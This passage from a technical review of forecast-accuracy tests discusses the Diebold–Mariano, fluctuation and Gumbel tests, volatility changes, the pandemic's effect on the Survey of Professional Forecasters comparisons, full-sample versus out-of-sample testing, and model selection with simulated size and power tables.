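| Last 10% | 400 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 31.6% | 22.3% |
| First and last 10%, in opposite directions | 100 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| First and last 10%, in opposite directions | 400 | 3.1% | 8.5% | 46.8% | 33.8% |

With 400 forecasts, the Gumbel test detects short-lived differences that the Diebold–Mariano test misses, although some of its rejections are due to its size of 8.3% in this setting. With 100 forecasts, it rejects hardly more often than when the null is true. A test by Lan and colleagues, which takes the maximum over randomly drawn subsamples, also has little power against these differences.

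The Gumbel test has much less power than the Diebold–Mariano test when the difference in accuracy is constant. Suppose the Diebold–Mariano test would detect a constant difference 80% of the time with 200 forecasts. The expected average difference must then be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Averaged over nine forecasts, the same difference is only 0.6 standard errors from zero, far below the threshold of 3.96. The Gumbel test can therefore complement the Diebold–Mariano test but can't replace it.

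### Professional forecasters in recessions

Demetrescu and colleagues applied eight tests to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants don't publish their methods. They compared the survey, a no-change forecast and three autoregressive forecasts in pairs for output, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. Five horizons and five releases of the data brought the total to almost 1,000 comparisons, each covering between 124 and 227 quarters. For samples of this length, the rule of thumb gives windows of six to ten quarters.

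The tests with short windows produced most of the small p-values, while the Diebold–Mariano test and the fluctuation test with a window of 0.4P mostly found no significant difference. For housing starts, the survey's advantage came largely from the recessions of the early 1980s and the pandemic, and otherwise the methods performed about equally well. For output and unemployment, the survey forecasts adjusted to the pandemic faster than the simple methods did. For inflation, most of the evidence came from the financial crisis that began in 2008. The evidence was strongest at short horizons and against the no-change forecast.

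These comparisons overlap heavily, so they aren't 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Some of the rejections may also be false, because the versions of the tests that allow for changing volatility generally gave fewer small p-values. For housing starts, the p-values were distributed roughly as they would be if every null were true.

### Changing variance

US output and inflation became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, and so did many loss differentials. Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse (2021), in *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*, worked out which tests remain valid under such a change. With a small bandwidth and normal critical values, the Diebold–Mariano test is valid in large samples, because its variance estimate converges to the average long-run variance. Fixed-b critical values aren't valid, as noted in the third section. The fluctuation test is invalid with any bandwidth,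 because it scales each window's mean loss differential by the average variance of the full sample.

In one example from the 2026 simulations, the variance of the forecast errors rises fivefold for the last fifth of the record. Under squared loss, this raises the variance of the differential about 25-fold, so F is about twice as variable in those windows as the test assumes. The short-window fluctuation test rejected a true null 34% of the time with 50 forecasts and about 75% with 400, while the Diebold–Mariano test rejected it between 3% and 4.4% of the time.

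The 2021 paper corrects the tests with a wild bootstrap. The researcher multiplies each differential by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to obtain critical values. The artificial series have mean 0 but keep the volatility pattern of the data. For estimated models, the bootstrap must also reproduce the estimation error, which again requires knowing the model.

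On data from 1969 to 2017, the bootstrap gave strong evidence that the survey of professional forecasters was more accurate, especially for the current quarter, while the usual critical values gave notably weaker evidence. The survey's advantage shrank considerably in the 1980s, and the forecasts were about equally accurate from the middle of that decade. Changing volatility may therefore explain some of the non-rejections by fixed-b tests in long samples.

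A test can also gain power by accounting for changes in variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity*, estimate how the variance changes over time and use the estimates to reweight the differentials. Suppose the mean differential is 0.25 throughout, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first 50 periods and 0.5 in the last 50. The ordinary average is 1.7 standard errors from zero. Weighting each differential by the inverse of its variance makes it 3.6. Their tests gave more evidence of differences than the original test in forecasts of the dollar–sterling exchange rate.

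The gain depends on a constant mean. If one forecast is better mainly in volatile recessions, the weights reduce the influence of those periods.

In a related adjustment for the Gumbel test, the researcher divides each differential by an estimate of its local standard deviation before computing the windows. In the example with the late rise in variance, this brought the size to about 5% with 400 forecasts. With 50 forecasts, too few to estimate the local variance well, the size was still 12% to 13%.

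### Instability over one or a few quarters

A very short, extreme episode can hide all the other evidence. Suppose one differential has a value x far larger than the others. The numerator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, √P × d̄, is then about x/√P. The variance estimate is about x²/P, so the denominator is about |x|/√P and the statistic is close to 1 or −1. Iacone and colleagues prove that this happens in large samples when the shock grows faster than √P. By the same arithmetic, the largest F is about √(P/w). For a window of 30% of the record, that is 1.83, well below the threshold of 3.01. For the Gumbel test with P = 200 and w = 9, it is 4.7, above the threshold of 3.96. A single extreme quarter can therefore make the Gumbel test reject even if neither forecast was better in expectation.

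The pandemic had this effect on a comparison of the professional forecasters with a forecast of zero growth in US nominal output. Both forecasts were for the current quarter, and the loss was the squared error:

| Period | Root mean squared error, survey | Root mean squared error, zero growth | Diebold–Mariano (critical value 2.03) | Most negative F (critical value 3.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 | −5.83 |
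| 2000 to third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 | −2.49 |

The survey's relative advantage grew in 2020, but adding those three quarters turned a clear rejection into a non-rejection.

If researchers know when the episode happened, Iacone and colleagues recommend a test by Andrews, which they call the S test. It rejects if the differential's squared deviation in that period is larger than 95% of its squared deviations in ordinary periods. If the date is unknown, researchers can use the MAX procedure, which compares the largest squared differential in a monitoring period with the largest in an earlier training period. If nothing has changed, the chance that the overall maximum falls in the monitoring period is that period's share of the record, so with 80 quarters of training and three of monitoring, the false positive rate is 3/83 = 3.6%.

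One simulation used 80 forecasts from two noisy measurements of the same predictor, with the noise variance of one measurement raised. When the noise was eight times as large in the last period only, the S test rejected 67% of the time, the MAX procedure 61%, the Diebold–Mariano test 3% and the fluctuation test 2%. When the noise was four times as large throughout, the Diebold–Mariano test always rejected, while the S test and the MAX procedure rejected about 5% of the time.

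For the pandemic, the MAX procedure rejected by a wide margin. The S test also rejected when its covariance estimate used only the earlier quarters. When the estimate included the pandemic, the S statistic was 0.21, against a critical value of 1.92, because the shock had again inflated the variance.

Both tests assume that the differentials have the same distribution in every period if nothing has changed. A crisis that makes both forecasts more erratic can therefore cause a rejection even if neither is better in expectation. Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short periods of extreme instability from the average. Since the professional forecasters' advantage came largely from recessions, a researcher who does this should report the excluded quarters separately.

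## What the reviews conclude, and whether to choose models by these tests

Two handbook surveys cover most of this theory. West's *Forecast Evaluation* (2006) summarises the large-sample results, mainly for comparisons of a few models. In a 2013 chapter, Clark and McCracken started from West's survey and added their own simulations. Later work has changed some of their advice, and Diebold questions whether researchers should use these tests to compare models at all.

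### Size at long horizons

Clark and McCracken called accurate size at multistep horizons an "unresolved challenge", which gets harder as the horizon grows and the number of forecasts falls. To find out which variance estimators help, they simulated series based on US data and forecast the change in inflation four and eight quarters ahead. The small model contained only a constant, and the larger one added one or three predictors. They estimated both on an expanding sample and simulated 5,000 samples per setting.

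The table shows the size of the Clark–West test at a nominal level of 10% when population-level loss is equal. The test uses the Newey–West estimator with about 1.5h lags, normal critical values and R = 120.

| Extra predictors | Horizon | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 20.2% | 15.2% |

In the worst case, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction reduced the size from 20.2% to 15.7%. The Andrews–Monahan estimator, which first filters out some of the autocorrelation and then chooses its bandwidth from the data, reduced it to 12.2%. With bootstrap critical values, the size did not exceed 12% in any setting.

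The Diebold–Mariano test of equal finite-sample loss also rejected a true null too often. With 20 eight-step forecasts, R = 80 and one extra predictor, its size was 27.0% when it used the Newey–West estimator and normal critical values. Clark and McCracken recommended the bootstrap for both null hypotheses. For researchers who prefer normal critical values, they recommended either the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction or the Andrews–Monahan estimator.

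Coroneo and Iacone quote the "unresolved challenge" sentence and argue that fixed-smoothing critical values resolve that challenge. Their simulations, described in the third section, support this for equal finite-sample loss when the dependence is moderate. Harvey and colleagues also found that the periodogram test performs better than the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction at multistep horizons, so the advice to use that correction for long-horizon tests of finite-sample loss is out of date.

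The advice to bootstrap tests of equal population-level loss still holds for nested models, whose Diebold–Mariano statistic isn't normal even in large samples.

### A puzzle under the rolling scheme

In their 2010 chapter, Clark and McCracken found a pattern that Giacomini and White's theory doesn't predict. They compared one-step forecasts from two nested models with equal finite-sample loss, using a rolling window of 100 observations and one extra predictor. According to the theory, the size of a one-sided 10% test with normal critical values should approach 10% as the number of forecasts grows. Instead, it fell below 5% and barely recovered:

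| Forecasts | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 12.9% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 5.2% |

They suggested that the theory might become accurate only very slowly. McCracken's later work on overlapping windows offers a more specific explanation. Overlap creates negative autocorrelation, which a variance estimate with few lags leaves out, so the standard error is too large. In the example comparing a zero forecast with a rolling average, this would reduce the size of a one-sided 10% test to about 6% when the window is long, close to the figures in the table.

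Clark and McCracken's bootstrap for equal finite-sample loss instead rejected too often in the longest samples. Its size was 12.5% with 1,000 forecasts and 13.7% with 2,000.

### Tests of encompassing

Busetti and Marcucci (2013), in *Comparing forecast accuracy*, simulated several tests on nested dynamic regressions. ENC-F, the F-type encompassing test that Clark and McCracken proposed, had the highest size-adjusted power, but it rejected slightly too often when there were few forecasts or when the models were partly misspecified. The ranking of the tests was about the same for one-step and multistep forecasts.

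In a 2009 working paper, Busetti, Marcucci and Veronese found that the advantage of ENC-F shrinks in longer records and at longer horizons. In those cases, an ordinary encompassing test becomes more attractive, and it needs no special tables because it uses normal critical values.

The working paper also compares non-nested models, where encompassing tests were much better than tests of equal squared error at telling correct models from misspecified ones. But the two kinds of test have different null hypotheses. Suppose the errors of two forecasts are u + v₁ and u + v₂, where u is an unforeseeable shock and v₁ and v₂ are independent mistakes with the same variance. The forecasts are equally accurate, but the encompassing term e₁(e₁ − e₂) has a mean equal to the variance of v₁, so forecast 1 doesn't encompass forecast 2. By symmetry, forecast 2 doesn't encompass forecast 1. An encompassing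 test can therefore reject in both directions, which is a good reason to average the forecasts but doesn't show that either is better.

Simulation results differ for persistent data. Busetti and Marcucci found that highly persistent predictors reduce power but hardly affect size, while Khalaf and Saunders found that many methods over-reject. The correlation between shocks to the predictors and shocks to the target series may explain part of the difference. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, their bootstrap tests over-rejected modestly when this correlation was strong and the predictors were highly persistent.

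### Diebold's case for using the full sample

In the 2015 version of the retrospective, Diebold objects that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, but much of the literature uses it to compare models by constructing artificial forecast records. Diebold argues that there are simpler and more compelling ways to compare models using the full sample, and that the belief that out-of-sample analysis protects against overfitting is largely false. Out-of-sample analysis may still be useful for learning how well forecasts performed in the past.

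The main statistical argument for using the full sample is power. Inoue and Kilian used theory and simulations to argue that out-of-sample tests of predictive ability have less power than full-sample tests. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) explained this loss of power in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*. For nested models with an expanding window, the out-of-sample statistic is approximately the full-sample Wald statistic minus the Wald statistic from the first R observations, with an adjustment for estimation error.

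The example of a zero forecast and an average shows why. Suppose the shocks have variance 1, and let W_t be the Wald statistic for a zero mean after t observations, which is t times the squared average. If the first t − 1 observations have the average a and the next observation is y, then

W_t − W_{t−1} = [(t − 1)/t] × (2ay − a²) + y²/t

The term 2ay − a² equals y² − (y − a)², which is the loss differential. When t is large, each loss differential is therefore about equal to the increase in the Wald statistic minus y²/t. Over the P forecasts, if the mean is small, the y²/t terms add up to about ln[(R + P)/R], so

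sum of the loss differentials ≈ W_{R+P} − W_R − ln[(R + P)/R]

The left side is essentially the MSE-F statistic, since the mean squared error is close to 1. Under the null hypothesis, W_{R+P} − W_R is distributed like 2√(P/(R + P)) times the product of two independent standard normal variables. When R = P, this gives a 5% critical value of about 1.56.

Suppose there are 200 observations with an average of 0.2, and R = P = 100. The full-sample Wald statistic is 8, well above its critical value of 3.84. The out-of-sample result depends on when the evidence appeared:

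| Average of first 100 | Average of last 100 | Full-sample Wald statistic | Out-of-sample statistic | Out-of-sample test rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 8.0 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.40 | 0 | 8.0 | −8.7 | No |

If the true mean is 0.2 throughout, the differences between the first two rows are just chance. The same approximation gives the power of each test for 200 observations:

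| Test | R | P | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample | 150 | 50 | 52% |
| Out-of-sample | 100 | 100 | 63% |
| Out-of-sample | 50 | 150 | 71% |
| Full-sample Wald | – | – | 81% |

Non-nested models follow a similar pattern. If the models are estimated by least squares and judged by squared error, then for a given total sample the expected value of the Diebold–Mariano statistic is proportional to √(P/(R + P)), where R is the number of observations used for estimation and P the number used for evaluation. If a test that used every observation would have 80% power, the Diebold–Mariano test would have 51% power with half the sample reserved for estimation and 29% with three quarters reserved.

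Clark and McCracken therefore suggest a P/R of at least 1, and perhaps much higher. The best ratio can be smaller when estimation error affects the variance. In the earlier electricity example with linex loss and the fixed scheme, their formula gives a P/R of about 2.2.

Their rule is based only on power, and they warn that size distortions tend to be worse when P/R is large. McCracken's result for the fixed scheme and Escanciano and Parra's advice on machine-learning forecasts are further reasons for caution.

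### Reasons to compare forecasts anyway

A full-sample test of whether a coefficient is zero concerns population-level loss, but a forecaster choosing between estimated models needs a finite-sample comparison. A population-level test can still serve as a first screen, because if it gives no evidence for the larger model, a finite-sample test won't either.

Clark and McCracken's preferred argument for out-of-sample tests is that predictive ability can change over time. In the third row of the table of averages, the mean was 0.4 in the first half of the record and zero in the second. The full-sample test rejects a zero mean, but a forecaster who used the average in the second half would have done worse than one who forecast zero, as reflected in the out-of-sample statistic of −8.7. Clark and McCracken showed in 2005 that full-sample tests readily detect predictive ability that existed at any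 time in the sample, while out-of-sample tests are better at showing whether it still exists at the end.

Another common argument is that out-of-sample tests protect against data mining. Suppose a researcher tries ten useless, unrelated predictors and keeps the one with the most significant coefficient. The chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researcher then tests the chosen predictor on data not used in the search, the chance of a false rejection returns to 5%. Clark confirmed this in simulations in 2004.

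The protection disappears if the researcher also tries all ten predictors out of sample and reports the best result. Inoue and Kilian argue that out-of-sample tests are then no more robust to data mining than full-sample tests, and that it is better to use full-sample tests with critical values that account for the search. Such critical values also exist for out-of-sample tests. When Clark and McCracken compared one benchmark with up to 128 larger models, their bootstrap for the best result had a size close to the nominal level in most designs, but the bootstrap that White proposed in 2000 for comparing many forecasts rejected far too rarely for nested models.

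Researchers can also try many dates for splitting the sample and report the one that gives the best result. Hansen and Timmermann, and separately Rossi and Inoue, found that this causes many false rejections, and both pairs developed tests that allow for the search. Rossi and Inoue's test takes the largest statistic over a range of dates and compares it with a larger critical value. In simulations, they found gains in power over a single split, but Clark and McCracken note that most of these gains seem to come from series whose predictability changes over time.

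Data revisions are another reason to reconstruct forecasts. A full-sample comparison normally uses the latest figures for GDP and other series, which forecasters didn't have at the time. A forecast comparison can use the figures published at each date, though most studies don't. Revisions also affect the tests themselves. Clark and McCracken showed in 2009 that if revisions are predictable, the usual Diebold–Mariano statistic for nested models diverges even when the null hypothesis of equal population-level loss is true. The revisions keep the numerator random in large samples, while the usual variance estimate in the denominator shrinks to zero. With a variance estimate based on West's formula, the statistic is generally approximately normal.

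Diebold's objection doesn't apply to surveys, market prices or proprietary forecasts, because the models behind them are unknown or don't exist. Researchers have no model to re-estimate on the full sample, so the forecast record is the only evidence.

### Choosing the simpler model unless a test rejects

Many forecasters use these tests to select models, keeping the simpler model unless the test favours the more complex one. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that hypothesis testing is the wrong framework for this choice. A forecaster has to choose a model, and a test often gives no decision. A test also keeps the null hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong, but the forecaster has no reason to treat the simpler model as the default, since a more complex model takes little more effort to use. Exactly equal accuracy is also implausible, because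 different models are different approximations of a complicated economy.

Kunst simulated series of the form

x_t = φx_{t−1} + ε_t + θε_{t−1}

and varied φ and θ between 0 and 1. Each series gave ten one-step forecasts, each from a model estimated on the previous 100 observations, and Kunst applied the Diebold–Mariano test under absolute loss at the 5% level. The first comparison was between a model with only the φ term (an autoregression) and one with only the θ term (a moving average). The test favoured the autoregression more than half the time only when φ was above 0.9, and it favoured the moving average at most 40% of the time. If all values of φ and θ were equally likely, the test would fail to choose between the models in about 90% of cases.

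Ten forecasts are too few to assess the test's power fairly, and they also distort its size. When the true θ was zero, at least 20% of tests still rejected equal accuracy between the autoregression and a model with both terms. Some of these rejections are correct, because estimating the unnecessary coefficient makes forecasts slightly worse, but others occur because normal critical values are too small for ten forecasts.

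Kunst's conceptual argument doesn't depend on low power. In simulations of model selection, information criteria, which weigh a model's fit against its number of coefficients, were better at finding the true model than forecast comparisons, with or without a test. Forecast comparisons could do better at finding the best forecasting model, and the test's tendency to favor simple models sometimes helped.

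Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, explain why adding a test to a comparison of out-of-sample errors may be too cautious. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a coefficient if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 2. In large samples, this is the same as requiring a t statistic beyond ±√2 (about ±1.41), a significance level of about 16%. When P and R grow in proportion, choosing the model with the smaller out-of-sample squared error works much like the AIC, which is designed to give good forecasts. Also requiring significance at the 5% level pushes the choice further towards the simpler model.

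The table shows the effect for a forecaster who predicts either zero or the average of R observations. Its entries are the expected squared error minus the expected loss if the mean were known, in units of σ²/R. In the last two columns, the forecaster uses the average only if the t statistic of those R observations is beyond the threshold.

| True mean, in standard errors | Always zero | Always the average | Threshold 1.41 (AIC) | Threshold 1.96 (5% test) |
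|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.95 |

The 5% rule does better than the AIC only when the true mean is smaller than about one standard error. When the mean is two or three standard errors from zero, the 5% rule often discards a useful estimate, and its excess loss is about 50% larger than the AIC's.

Costantini and Kunst tested this with actual forecast comparisons. In their main design, the series again had a φ term and a θ term, and the choice was between an autoregression and the correct model. The autoregression forecast better over a sizeable range of true values, even when θ wasn't zero, but this range shrank as the sample grew from 50 to 100 observations. They used the second half of each sample for one-step forecasts from an expanding window and then compared six ways of choosing a model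 for the next forecast:

- the smaller squared error, with no test
- the smaller squared error, but the complex model only if a Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values was significant
- the same rule with a bootstrapped Diebold–Mariano test
- the same rule with Clark and McCracken's F-type test
- the same rule with the Giacomini–White test
- the AIC on the full sample

Costantini and Kunst also simulated non-nested models, a model of US output that switches between regimes, and a system of three UK series. In the version published in 2020, they report that testing improved accuracy in some small samples, especially with the F-type test and the bootstrapped Diebold–Mariano test. But most of the evidence went against testing, and choosing the model with the smaller squared error without a test was best in many cases.

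If switching models is free, a forecaster who has only the two records should therefore usually choose the forecast with the smaller average loss, whether or not the difference is significant. A significance test makes more sense when switching is expensive, for example because staff would have to rebuild a system. The forecaster should then test whether the gain exceeds the cost of switching, instead of testing against a difference of zero.

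### "No significant difference" and "equally good"

A confidence interval for the expected loss differential shows why a non-rejection doesn't prove that two forecasts are equally good. The interval contains every value that the test wouldn't reject, so after a non-rejection it includes nonzero values as well as zero. It is d̄ plus or minus the critical value times the standard error, and it should use the same variance estimator and critical value as the test.

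Coroneo and Iacone's comparison of euro-area inflation forecasts, described in the section on persistent differentials, shows how much a confidence interval adds to the test result. One quarter ahead, the average squared error of the constant 2% forecast exceeded that of the autoregression by 1.28. The periodogram statistic with m = 2 was 2.14, so the standard error was about 0.60. With a critical value of 2.78 from t(4), the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.38 to 2.94. It includes zero, so the test doesn't reject equal accuracy, but it also includes large advantages for the autoregression. Eight quarters ahead, the difference was 0.11, with an interval from about −0.57 to 0.79. The test doesn't reject there either, and the data give little evidence about which forecast is better.

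The interval is only as reliable as the test used to construct it. In this example, the loss differentials were so persistent that even these wide intervals may be too narrow.

To show that two forecasts are about equally good, a researcher needs to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and this sets the margin. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that the difference is smaller than the margin. The level is 5% because the procedure combines two one-sided 5% tests, one against each end of the margin.

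This takes a lot of data. In the inflation example from the first section, the loss differential had a standard deviation of 0.5 and a long-run variance three times its ordinary variance. If a difference of 0.10 in average squared error would matter, ruling it out would require a standard error of at most 0.061, even if the observed difference were exactly zero. That would take about 200 quarters, or 50 years, of forecasts.
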